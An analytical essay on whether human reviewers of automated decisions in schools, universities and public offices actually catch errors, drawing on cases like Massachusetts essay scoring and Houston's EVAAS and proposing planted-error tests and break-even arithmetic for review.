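Massachusetts began considering computer scoring of state test essays in 2018, mainly to report results faster and perhaps to save money, according to *Preliminary Information on Automated Test Scoring*, a memo by its education commissioner (Riley, 2018). In 2025 a technical fault gave about 1,400 of 750,000 essays the wrong score. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a teacher at a Lowell elementary school noticed in mid-July that some students' scores didn't match their essays. Two scores were off by one or two points. A third essay had received zero out of seven, and a district official re-marked it and gave it a six.

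The state's rules already included a human check, in which people also score 10 per cent of the essays in grades 3 to 8. If the affected essays were spread evenly, about 140 of them should have gone to a human marker. The state hasn't explained why this check didn't reveal the fault. The markers may have scored all 140 correctly, but 140 unusual results out of some 75,000 are easy to miss among ordinary disagreements between markers. Or the fault may have arisen after the check.

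The teacher had no power to change a score. But the state sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems before the scores become final, so the teacher told the principal, the district told the state, and the testing contractor rescored the essays. The state said the problem affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, although 1,400 essays averages almost ten per district. With so few in each district, most teachers would have had little reason to suspect anything other than a student having a bad day.

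### When teachers are the ones judged

Houston's school district evaluated teachers with EVAAS, software that predicts students' test scores from their earlier results and attributes any difference between the predicted and actual scores to the teacher. If a class is predicted to average 60 but averages 57, the teacher's score falls. The district used these scores in decisions about bonuses and dismissals. The vendor kept the method secret, so neither teachers who doubted a score nor managers who relied on it could recalculate it.

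The teachers' union sued. In May 2017 a federal judge rejected several of its claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to use. But he allowed the claim about fair procedure to go to trial, because teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district had also said it couldn't simply correct one score, since a new calculation might change other teachers' scores. As Wang recounts, the parties settled and the district agreed to stop using the system. Managers had the authority to keep a teacher with a poor score, but could not find out whether the score contained a mistake.

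In Italy, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly recruited teachers to posts after a 2015 school reform. Some went to provinces far from home or to types of school they hadn't asked for, while colleagues with lower rankings got the posts they wanted. A teacher ranked 40th didn't need expertise in AI to see that something was wrong when the teacher ranked 95th got a better post, but nobody could explain why it had happened.

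The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers on 8 April 2019 (judgment 2270). It welcomed software for large, repetitive procedures, but treated an algorithm as an administrative rule in technical form. The people affected must therefore be able to learn how it works, and a court must be able to review it fully. In December 2019 (judgment 8472), the court added that a person must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or refute it. For a rule as mechanical as this one, disclosure might have helped more than a human reviewer, because thousands of teachers had good reason to check their own placements.

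### Who could have caught the errors?

| Case | Was there a reviewer? | Competence | Authority | Reason to look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England, 2020 | Very few people reviewed individual results | Teachers knew the students, but graded generously | Teachers had none once the model had run | Weak: totals looked sound, and appeals came later |
| Australian Catholic University, 2024 | Yes, misconduct staff | Often poor | Yes, they could dismiss a case | Yes, but the flag itself suggested guilt |
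| Massachusetts, 2025 | Markers for a 10 per cent sample, then a teacher | Good | The teacher could only report the problem | A zero that didn't fit the student's essay |
| Houston, until 2017 | Yes, managers | None for checking the score | Yes | Weak: they could not see a mistake |
| Italy, from 2016 | Apparently nobody before the assignments took effect | The teachers could compare rankings | The teachers could only go to court | Strong for the teachers, weak for the ministry |

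In England, Massachusetts and Italy, the people best placed to see the error had no formal power over the result. England could have helped its teachers by letting them challenge a grade before results day. The same power would have done little in Houston, where managers could already disagree but had nothing to base a disagreement on.

Texas provides some evidence that the last column matters more than the usual focus on competence and authority suggests. The state has used automated scoring for written test answers since December 2023, and people review a quarter of the scores. Requests to rescore reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 a year later and 64,489 in spring 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*), although administrators could ask for rescoring throughout. Allison Matney, who directs a Texas centre for school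 accountability, attributes the rise to media coverage and to superintendents talking to each other. Districts also have something to gain, since 11 districts and campuses were due to receive better state ratings after rescoring in 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*).

The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, or about one for every five requests. Computers had given 58 per cent of these scores and people 42 per cent, so the computers were not responsible for all the corrected scores. The human share is surprisingly large, since people review only a quarter of scores. This doesn't show that human markers are worse, because the software may pass the hardest answers to them.

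San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5 per cent of all written answers on the reading tests. The true error rate may be higher, because nobody reread most of the other answers. A wrong score stands if the district never requests rescoring, and districts have no reason to report scores that are too high.

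### What exam bodies and universities now require

Exam bodies disagree about whether a machine's mark may stand without human review. In England, Ofqual does not accept AI as the sole marker of a student's work. Guidance from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the large exam boards, requires a human assessor to review the whole piece of work and decide the mark, whatever an AI tool proposes. Texas lets most automated scores stand unless someone asks for a review, and state officials say that scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. In New Jersey's new tests, machines will score about 75 per cent of essay responses, according to the newsletter ClassCloud.

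Massachusetts uses both approaches. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, updated in September 2025, requires one automated and one human score for every grade 10 essay. In grades 3 to 8, the automated score usually stands, apart from the 10 per cent sample.

Human markers face stricter rules than most public offices set for reviewers. Markers in Massachusetts need a four-year degree with some courses in the subject. They train on each question separately, discuss practice answers, and then score a qualifying set. Anyone who fails to score it accurately in two attempts may not mark that question. The qualifying set tests competence directly, whereas a benefits office would typically record only that an officer attended a course. The hardship fund could test its reviewers in the same way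 with twenty old applications, including three with loan instalments.

Universities' rules on misconduct are less precise. The University of Melbourne requires staff to consider additional evidence before they report a student, according to its student magazine, Farrago. The student union's advocacy service says that many accusations in 2023 rested on an AI detector's score alone, but that staff training and policy reforms in 2025 have improved the situation.

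Requiring more evidence can greatly reduce the share of accusations that are false. In the earlier example, with 160 correct and 98 false flags, suppose staff find some independent sign of AI use, such as invented references, in 60 per cent of the guilty cases and 10 per cent of the innocent ones. If they pursue only those cases, they accuse 96 guilty students and about 10 innocent ones, and the false share falls from 38 to 9 per cent. However, they do not accuse the other 64 guilty students. A second AI detector would help much less, because it would probably react to the same features of the text.

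Yao compared the public guidance of 30 universities in five English-speaking countries and found it clearer about when students may use AI than about what evidence the university will accept. Safeguards such as appeals and caution about false accusations were uneven. Four language models scored the guidance, and no person coded the same texts for comparison, so Yao treats the exact scores as exploratory.

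Few rules specify what happens while a case is open. The University of Kent's blog post about AI in university services, *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?*, asks whether a reviewer can reverse an action already taken. At Australian Catholic University, a reviewer could dismiss the accusation against Madeleine but couldn't reopen a recruitment round. Leaving marks on the transcript until a panel reaches a finding would protect students like her even when the review is slow.

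### The Helsinki exercise

The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, was an early attempt to put the Act's oversight rule into practice. It applied the draft Article 14 to AI-HOKS, a system for identifying vocational students in Helsinki who might need support. It divided each of the article's five requirements into technical measures, measures for the staff who use the system, and governance measures.

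To be able to disregard the AI's output, teachers need technical access to the student data without the AI's analysis, so that they can form their own view. Staff measures should leave them free to decide what support a student needs and let them raise concerns with the engineers. The governance measures also require authority and competence.

The plan calls for engineers to build the AI as a separate module, so that staff could switch it off while students and teachers kept access to grades and course lists. This would remove a common reason for leaving a faulty system on, which is that other services depend on it.

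The exercise also covers students the system fails to identify, an error that someone reviewing only flags would never see. If a teacher thinks such a student would benefit from help, the teacher should feel free to offer it. This makes good use of the teacher's personal knowledge, and a mistake does little harm, since the student can usually decline. Under the model's suggestions, the city's education division would counter automation bias by explaining how it considered other information or alternative outcomes before it reached a decision. Teachers and managers would also agree in advance who answers for decisions informed by the algorithm.

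The document leaves open, in brackets, whether students, parents and managers should also be able to decide when not to use the system, and how they would interact with the data. Students and parents could add a great deal, because a fall in attendance may have a cause that only the family knows. Like the final Act, the model sets no limit on caseload, so a teacher with 150 students and no free period may have no time to think about a student the system missed.

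## How can an organisation test whether its reviewers make a difference?

An organisation can check its human review with a checklist or an experiment. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, take sample checklist items from Article 14 of the AI Act, such as whether staff know about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. In an experiment, staff oversee the system for a set period while someone counts how many wrong outputs they find and correct.

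The checklist takes little effort, but an office could tick every item and still miss most errors. An experiment needs people who know how to design one, and the office may have to repeat it when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest using both, running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. An office like the hardship fund, which makes thousands of similar decisions a year, can run a useful experiment that is fairly small.

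### The arithmetic of review

Let N be the number of cases, e the share of AI recommendations that are wrong, and d the catch rate. Reviewers can also introduce errors by overturning recommendations that were right, so let f be the share of right recommendations that they overturn. *Keeping an Eye on AI* likewise covers both the risks from the AI and those that human intervention introduces.

The system makes Ne errors, of which the reviewers miss Ne(1 − d). They also create N(1 − e)f new ones. This gives:

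errors left = N[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f]

override rate = ed + (1 − e)f

At the hardship fund, N is 10,000 and e is 5 per cent, so 500 recommendations are wrong and 9,500 are right. If the officers overturn 2 per cent of the right ones, they create 190 new errors.

| Catch rate | Wrong recommendations missed | Right recommendations overturned | Errors left | Override rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
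| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| 20% | 400 | 190 | 590 | 2.9% |
| 38% | 310 | 190 | 500 | 3.8% |
| 60% | 200 | 190 | 390 | 4.9% |

Review reduces errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f. For the fund, d must exceed 0.95 × 0.02 / 0.05, or 38 per cent. An officer who catches one in five wrong recommendations leaves the students worse off as a group than if the university had sent out the system's recommendations without review.

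The more accurate the software, the larger the share of its errors officers must catch to remove more errors than they add. If 2.5 per cent of recommendations were wrong, the officers would need to catch more than 78 per cent of the errors. If fewer than about 2 per cent were wrong, even officers who caught every error would add more errors than they removed, unless they also overturned fewer correct recommendations.

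The formula counts all errors equally, although some matter more than others. Suppose all 500 wrong recommendations are refusals, out of 3,000 recommended refusals a year. Of the 190 right recommendations that the officers overturn, about 50 would be refusals that become undeserved grants, and 140 would be grants that become undeserved refusals. The fund would wrongly refuse 340 students if the officers caught 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 540 if they caught 20 per cent, compared with 500 without review. The university should therefore calculate d and f separately for grants and refusals.

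### Why a low override rate proves nothing

An officer who catches 60 per cent of the errors and never overturns a right recommendation has an override rate of 3.0 per cent and leaves 200 errors. The officer in the table who catches 20 per cent has an override rate of 2.9 per cent and leaves 590. A manager who saw only the override rates would think the two officers worked equally well.

An override rate alone does not show whether reviewers make a difference, because even a perfect reviewer would override the system only when it was wrong. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Perfect reviewers would do the same if the system were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, but careless reviewers might also follow it that often.

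A low override rate is still a good reason to look further. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition protects careful officers who usually agree with the AI because it is accurate.

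The share of overrides that were right is more informative. When the only choices are to grant or refuse, each right override removes an error and each wrong one adds one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the table, the share is 300 out of 490 (61 per cent) at the higher catch rate and 100 out of 290 (34 per cent) at the lower one. The university could estimate this share by giving a sample of overridden files to an experienced officer who sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision.

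That check shows whether the officers do more good than harm, but not how many errors they sign. Finding those errors is slow because someone has to decide signed files again. If the officers catch 60 per cent of errors, deciding 500 signed files again would reveal about ten that they missed.

### Planting wrong recommendations in the queue

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work contained no defect, an obvious one or a hidden one. It distinguishes perceived oversight (how thorough and confident people say they were), behavioural oversight (whether they looked for evidence beyond the agent's first output) and effective oversight (whether they found and dealt with the defect). Asking officers how carefully they review is easier than measuring effective oversight, but it covers only perceived oversight. A log of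 opened documents covers only behavioural oversight. To measure effective oversight, someone has to know where the errors are.

Weapons are so rare in passengers' bags that a security officer's ordinary work shows little about how many they would miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored images of prohibited items into X-ray images of real bags. The software records whether the officer reports the item, then tells them whether they were right. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep people alert when they oversee automated decisions.

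The hardship fund could do much the same. An analyst would take old applications on which two experienced officers had independently reached the same decision, and change the names, dates and other details so that nobody recognised the student. The analyst would then attach a wrong recommendation to each one, of a kind the system produces, such as a refusal that counts a loan instalment as income. One of these files would enter the queue each day for 50 working days. The officers would decide it like any other, and the software would stop the decision letter from going out.

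Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of the 50. The best estimate of d is then 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 46 to 72 per cent. If f is 2 per cent, the fund is left with 330 to 460 errors a year, so review helps even if d is only 46 per cent.

The same test gives little information about one person. An officer who catches six out of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from 31 to 83 per cent, a range that includes the 38 per cent threshold. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends aggregating data to get a large enough sample, and using a large library of items that represent what officers need to find. It also recommends accounting for difficulty, including the viewing angle and how cluttered the bag is. At the fund, a loan is easier to spot on the first page of a bank statement than on page seven, so a test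 made up of first-page loans would overstate an officer's catch rate.

Measuring f takes more cases because wrongly overturning a recommendation is rarer. If the officers overturn one of 50 right recommendations, the 95 per cent range for f is roughly 0.4 to 10 per cent. If they overturn ten of 500, the range is roughly 1.1 to 3.6 per cent. The university needn't plant these files, because most recommendations in the real queue are right, but someone has to decide a sample of those files again.

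Planting also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. One extra file a day raises the daily number of wrong recommendations from two to three, and officers who know about the test will probably pay more attention. Airports want this effect, but a university that ran the test for ten weeks and then stopped should expect the catch rate to fall afterwards.

### What a planted test found in education

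In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with the AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told participants that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They later excluded eight of the altered scores, for example because the experts' own views were unclear. A university should expect to discard some of its planted cases too.

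The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct scores. They noticed 29 per cent of the two-point errors and 55 per cent of the four-point ones. If the fund's officers caught errors and overturned correct recommendations at the same overall rates, they would miss 280 of the original 500 errors and create 950 new ones, leaving 1,230 in total.

Real officers would probably do less damage. The experts only had to mark their disagreement on a form, which is easier than overriding a decision, and the quality of a video is more a matter of opinion than the source of a bank payment. But the example shows that when errors are rare, a reviewer's false alarms can matter more than the errors they miss.

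Dong and colleagues also report that experts revised only 21 per cent of their own ratings where the AI score was a planted error, and conclude that people often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. The low revision rate is less worrying than it sounds because the experts had already scored each video on their own, so keeping their first rating was often the right response to a bad AI score.

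The fund should still record separately whether officers notice an error and whether they override the recommendation. The screen could include a box for "I think this recommendation is wrong", which the officer's manager cannot see. If officers tick it for 40 of the 50 planted files but override the recommendation in only 10, they can recognise errors and something else is stopping them from acting.

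### Fairness to officers and students

A secret test can feel like a trap to officers, so the university should tell them beforehand that the queue will contain planted files, roughly how many, and who will see the results. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information. This gives the idea credibility, but it doesn't settle how to treat staff who miss something.

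There are two reasons not to discipline officers over a low score: the samples are small, and the officer may not be the cause. The EDPS warns against using reviewers as scapegoats and asks organisations to look for the cause of a failure in the tools, alerts and procedures. If most officers miss the loan on page seven, the university should ask the company for a link to page seven. A target for caught errors alone would encourage officers to override anything doubtful, so the university should always report f alongside d.

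The university must never attach a false recommendation to a live application. If the officer missed it, the student could lose their rent money, and even if someone stopped the letter in time, the decision would be delayed. Invented documents may be safer than old applications, which contain bank statements and sometimes medical details. Reviewing 50 planted refusals at 23 minutes each takes about 19 hours, and unless the university pays for those hours, officers will have less time for real students.

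An average catch rate can hide unequal treatment. The analyst could plant pairs of files with the same finances and the same error, one from a student who writes fluently and one from a student who doesn't. If officers caught 80 per cent of the errors for fluent writers and 40 per cent for the others, the overall figure would still be 60 per cent. The analyst would need many more than 50 files to compare the two groups.

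### Testing authority

Job descriptions and software manuals describe the authority a reviewer should have. An auditor can check whether reviewers have that authority in practice by looking at what happened when one of them tried to use it.

| Question | Evidence | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened to past overrides? | A sample of overrides, followed through to the payment | The manager reversed them without new evidence |
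| How long did reviewers have? | Times of opening and signing, split by recommendation | Officers signed refusals before opening the bank statement |
| Has anyone ever used the stop? | The log, and a drill | Nobody knows who may switch the system off |
| Who appraises the reviewer? | Appraisal forms and reporting lines | The manager answers for speed or budget, and overrides count against the officer |

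The ICO already asks for some of this evidence. It expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and ensure they are independent and can influence senior decisions. Job descriptions should show the reporting lines. The ICO also expects organisations to have a way to re-examine decisions if one reviewer goes wrong.

If the manager has never reversed an override, officers may be free to disagree with the AI, or they may override it only when they know the manager will approve. To help tell which is true, the analyst could include some planted files in which the right decision is expensive or contradicts the manager's known views, and compare how often officers override the AI on those and on the other planted files.

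Average review times can also mislead. In the ICO's recruitment case study, an average over all candidates would hide how little time the manager spent on those marked red.

A drill is more informative than a record showing that nobody has ever stopped the system, since there may have been no need to stop it. One morning, the head of student support could ask an officer to have the recommendations switched off, time how long it takes, and count how many of the day's 40 applications staff can decide without them. A system could satisfy Langer and colleagues' checklist item on a stop button even if nobody dared to use the button.

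Courts may accept weaker evidence. LOTI describes a recent Austrian case in which the court listed controls that counted against treating a process as solely automated. They included training advisers to make independent assessments, routinely having people scrutinise results, keeping records, discussing outcomes with the people concerned, a right to independent review, and moderation of decisions. These controls are all worth having, but a university could have all of them and still have a catch rate of 20 per cent.

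### Training, information and workload

The EDPS proposes measures for all three. Training should cover how the system works, what it cannot do, and how to take back control. It should include real examples of wrong recommendations, because research shows that experiencing failures directly during training can reduce automation bias. Reviewers should also learn which errors do the most harm, and they need criteria for a good decision when a case has no objectively right answer. An officer at the fund would practise on cases with misread loans and learn that a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong grant.

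The EDPS recommends giving reviewers a confidence score and a clear rationale for each output, on a screen that doesn't overload them. For high-stakes decisions, it notes that many scholars prefer models simple enough for people to follow, such as decision trees, to complex ones with an explanation added afterwards. The effect of confidence scores also needs testing, since reviewers may find it harder to override a wrong recommendation marked "98 per cent certain" than one with no score.

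On workload, the EDPS asks for enough time for the judgement involved, along with stable contracts, fair pay and healthy hours, but it gives no number of files per day. In airport security, EU rules allow officers to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, which adds that little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which detection under a high workload began to fall after ten minutes, by 2 per cent at first and then faster. Reading applications is a different task, so rather than copy the 20-minute limit, the fund could compare the share of planted files its reviewers catch at nine in the morning and at half past four.

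The EDPS also suggests having a second person check critical decisions, either after the first or independently at the same time. The benefit depends on how their disagreements are resolved. Suppose 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and each officer catches 60 per cent of the errors and overturns 2 per cent of the right recommendations. A single officer would leave 390 wrong decisions. If two officers make mistakes independently and either can override alone, they miss 80 errors and create about 376, leaving 456. If both must agree to override, they miss 320 and create about four, leaving 324. Real officers tend to miss the same hard cases, so a second officer would probably help less than this.

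The EDPS calls for standard metrics of how well human oversight performs, and describes a proposal for institutions to publish the results of testing their oversight. Until such metrics exist, a university can measure d and f before and after each change. If the officers caught 20 of 50 planted errors before a course and 30 of a different 50 afterwards, the improvement would be 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range of about 1 to 39. That is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but the range is too wide to give a good estimate of its size.

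### What the Brazilian training study measured

Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, reports on two internal control units in the government of Brazil's Federal District. Staff took a 20-hour course, split into five classes, on how language models work, how to write instructions for them, and their legal and ethical risks. They then used free versions of commercial chatbots to help draft legal and audit documents, after removing personal data.

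In the health department's unit, the average processing time fell from 17.9 days in 2023 to 14.7 in 2024. In the economic development department's unit, it fell from 34 days in 2024 to 17 in 2025, while the number of technical reports rose from 66 to 122.

The study had no control group. Gomes designed the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the report that supplied the first unit's figures. New leadership and reorganised workflows arrived at the same time as the training, as Gomes acknowledges. The health unit also handled fewer cases, 1,581 compared with 1,752 the year before, which could explain part of its improvement. Gomes argues that a gain in a second unit with different work makes coincidence less likely, but Gomes led the change in both units.

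The more important limitation for human review is that the study measured speed and output, and Gomes does not report how many errors reviewers found. A person had to review every draft, and in the second unit the drafter, the supervisor and the signatory each did so. The first unit's report recorded no AI-related problems, but an office that missed its errors would also record none. Processing times can fall because staff draft faster or because they check less, and the published figures do not distinguish between the two. Planting fifty errors before the course and fifty after it, then comparing how many reviewers caught, would have helped to tell them apart.

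### Which cases reach the reviewer?

The hardship fund's officer signs every decision, but many organisations send reviewers only the outputs that look uncertain. Reviewers cannot correct errors in cases they never receive, so the catch rate for the whole process is the share of wrong outputs that reach a reviewer multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer corrects. If 40 per cent of wrong outputs reach a reviewer, who corrects 60 per cent of those, the process catches 24 per cent of all wrong outputs.

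In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how much the share of outputs flagged for human review can vary. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. The model's rate of agreement with human coders was similar in all eight, between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent. In every set-up, Yorke then flagged for human review any output with an extracted probability score below 0.99. This rule flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of outputs, depending on the set-up.

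The default set-up sent 36 per cent of its outputs to review, and these contained about 65 per cent of its errors, if we count every disagreement with the human coders as an error. A set-up that made the model reason step by step sent 0.9 per cent, containing about 2 per cent of its errors. Even perfect reviewers could have corrected no more than these shares of the errors. A manager who compared only the accuracy of the two set-ups would not have seen this difference.

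The experiment covers one model and one task, and the human labels are open to dispute. The extreme result may also come partly from how Yorke extracted the score. When the model reasons before it answers, the procedure may read a probability from the reasoning instead of the answer. The result would then reflect a fault in the procedure rather than real confidence, although a public office could easily build the same fault into its own software. Yorke also did not observe any reviewers, so the flagged shares show how much work would reach people but not what they would do with it.

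A higher threshold would send more outputs to reviewers, including more correct ones. An office could instead flag the outputs on which several set-ups disagree, but this would miss errors too. On 191 of the questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one.

What happens to a flagged case afterwards also matters. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of American food benefits in which flagged cases get no later ordinary review. A flagged error therefore remains if the reviewer fails to correct it, while ordinary review can still find errors that the AI did not flag. The simulation assumes that staff correct 80 per cent of flagged errors, and its results depend on that figure. An agency should test the figure before using it in its own plans.

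An organisation that uses software to decide which cases reviewers see should therefore plant its test cases before the software makes that decision. If it puts them straight into a reviewer's queue, it will measure how good the reviewer is but miss the errors in cases that the software never sends for review.

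## When should a safeguard other than case-by-case review carry the weight?

Suppose the university plants fifty errors and the hardship fund's officers catch ten. A catch rate of 20 per cent is well below the fund's break-even rate of 38 per cent, so their review leaves more wrong decisions than the software would alone. The university could train the officers, give them more time and test again. It could also move some of the six hours a day spent signing 40 files to testing the software, auditing samples or talking to students.

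### Green's case against human oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green's first objection is that people can't do what these policies require. An office can evade the first kind of policy by having someone rubber-stamp decisions. The second kind depends on officials using their discretion well, but London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Requiring "meaningful"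 involvement helps little, because explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and automation bias persists after training.

The second objection is that oversight policies make people feel safe about flawed software. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it may never change a sentence, and that if it may change one, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply. Oversight policies also shift blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of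 the time.

The first objection is somewhat overstated. A judge who detains someone the tool recommends releasing may be weighing factors the tool doesn't include, so the override isn't necessarily a mistake. Several of the experiments behind the claim tested members of the public recruited online. Green also acknowledges that the Allegheny hotline staff corrected many wrong scores. But the proposal depends only on the point that an agency shouldn't assume its reviewers can do the job, and the evidence supports that.

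Under the proposal, an agency must justify both the algorithm and its oversight in writing before using either. It first asks whether the use is acceptable at all, since better review can't rescue a system that violates basic rights. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
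| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency needs evidence that they can oversee it. Green suggests testing this in experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, and monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body must approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval before its departments use surveillance technology.

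The hardship fund falls into more than one cell, because adding up a student's income takes little discretion, while judging the need of a student who is estranged from their parents and has no payslips takes a lot. The university would have to justify the two parts separately, perhaps to a governing body with student members. Ten universities could share the cost of testing the same software, but each would still have to test its own officers, because their caseloads and managers differ. A council can approve a report without understanding it, just as an officer can sign a file without understanding it, and Green concedes that strong public participation remains an open challenge.

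### Is checking cheaper than doing?

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, the July 2026 paper on policing, argues that finding the errors in a language model's analysis requires redoing the analysis, so proper review conflicts with saving labour.

How strongly they do so depends on the cost of checking, which *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models. Let w be the time a task takes by hand, c the time to check the AI's version, e the share of AI outputs that are wrong and d the share of those errors that the check finds. If the person redoes each task in which they find an error, and running the AI costs almost nothing, the AI saves time only if

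c + edw < w.

Suppose an officer needs 30 minutes to decide an application by hand, and the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. If the officer redoes by hand every file in which a check finds an error, a three-minute check that finds 30 per cent of the errors takes an average of about 3.5 minutes per file. A 28-minute check that finds 95 per cent takes an average of 29.4 minutes, which saves the officer almost no time. In the model, obvious errors are quick to find, and deeper ones require independent recalculation or an expert.

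A thorough check can be quick. Consult, a British government tool, sorts responses to public consultations into themes. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test in which 125 people reviewed the tool's work on a consultation about disability benefits. The median check took 19 seconds, and reviewers left the themes unchanged for 73 per cent of responses. Each response and its proposed themes were short enough to fit on one screen. The reviewers saw the AI's themes first, so anchoring may explain part of the agreement.

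Errors in sorting also matter less than errors in refusing benefits. The reviewers' corrections moved each common theme by an average of half a place in the rankings. For a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. That is less than two seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. Checking a sample is enough if the aim is to rank themes, but accurate totals don't help a student who was wrongly refused.

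A clerk checking a legal citation can quickly find out whether the case exists, but has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI tools on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors, and the hardest errors to detect were those that misrepresented the cited source. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) describes the same problem in research done largely by AI agents, where the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that verification will fall further behind, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it.

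The policing argument therefore holds for free-form assessments, where the reviewer has to look for omissions and slanted wording. It is weaker for extracted facts. The amount of a payment has a right answer, and the university can test that step on old files. The paper would still treat the fund's software as general-purpose throughout if a language model read the bank statements, because it treats any system with a general-purpose model at one step that way. Its advice to prefer a narrow tool where one can do the job suits the fund, since a simple calculator can work out income without writing prose.

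Testing also shows which checks people can skip. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about lawyers who draft court filings with AI. Without measurements of where a tool fails on similar tasks, they must verify everything or accept a significant risk. If the fund's software read 1,000 payslips without a mistake, its true error rate on payslips would very probably be below 0.3 per cent, and officers could spend their time on bank statements instead. The university would have to repeat the test after each update.

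### When the AI is better than the reviewer

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

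People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people working alone classified 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews correctly, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. With the same set-up, people classified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly, the AI again 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

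*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are included. But the same team found a loss again for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI still did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed this comparison. Excluding outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

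These experiments mostly measure performance on set tasks. Participants in the hotel experiment had little information that the AI lacked, but the fund's officer can phone the student. The results in *AutoAnalysis* were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) similarly concludes that where the AI is already stronger at a decision task, people have repeatedly made the result worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. As the fund's software improves, its officers should therefore spend less time rechecking sums and more time finding out what the application doesn't contain.

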